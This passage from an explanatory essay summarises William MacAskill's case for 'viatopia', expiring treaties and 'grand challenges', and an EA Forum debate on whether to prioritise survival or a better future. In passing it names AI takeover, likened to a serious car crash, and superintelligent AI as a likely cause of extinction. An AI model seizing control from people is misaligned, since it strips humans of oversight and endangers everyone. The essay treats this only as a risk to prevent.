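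A pessimist has more reason to care about those choices. MacAskill suggests that she could work to prevent small groups from seizing power, give advanced AI good and reflective values, and improve decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. She might pay particular attention to neglected dangers within familiar problems. Many people worry about autocracy, for example, but MacAskill thinks very few study how to prevent military coups carried out with AI.

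She could also try to delay permanent decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests treaties that expire unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming or settling resources in space. It recommends prioritizing "grand challenges", which it defines as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The category includes extinction risks, but people who adopt it don't have to rank every such risk above all other problems.

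MacAskill proposes that pessimists aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a state, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and many possible futures would remain open. People would make major decisions after careful reflection. He prefers this to choosing a perfect society and trying to build it, because he thinks we know almost nothing about what the best future would look like, and some utopian movements of the twentieth century did terrible harm.

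A modest optimist might think that a decent civilisation is already close to viatopia once the immediate dangers have passed, while a pessimist thinks that people would still have to build it. How much good viatopia would do depends on what people would then decide. If almost nobody would adopt correct values even in these favourable conditions, viatopia would help mainly by keeping trade possible between the few who did and everyone else.

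Some work suits both optimists and pessimists because it makes extinction less likely and also improves the future if we survive. Dan Keys, a forum user, compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because you might die and because your life could be much worse if you survived. Preventing a war between great powers has the same benefits. A contributor to the EA Forum debate argued that work that does both seems to have more influence on the future than work that only tries to improve it. jackva questioned the value of the whole debate, arguing that few projects predictably serve one aim and not the other.

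Funders still have to choose when projects compete for the same money. A bunker that could keep a few thousand people alive through a pandemic mainly improves humanity's chance of survival, while rules for dividing up distant galaxies mainly affect what happens afterwards. If both cost the same, an optimist would usually fund the bunker, but a pessimist might fund the rules if she thought they would do lasting good.

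Robi Rahman, another participant, favoured working on survival now because dangerous technologies may pose the greatest threat soon after their invention, leaving plenty of time to improve the future later. He also gave the main objection to this plan, which is that superintelligent AI is the technology most likely to cause extinction, and people may also permanently settle which values will shape the future around the time it is invented.
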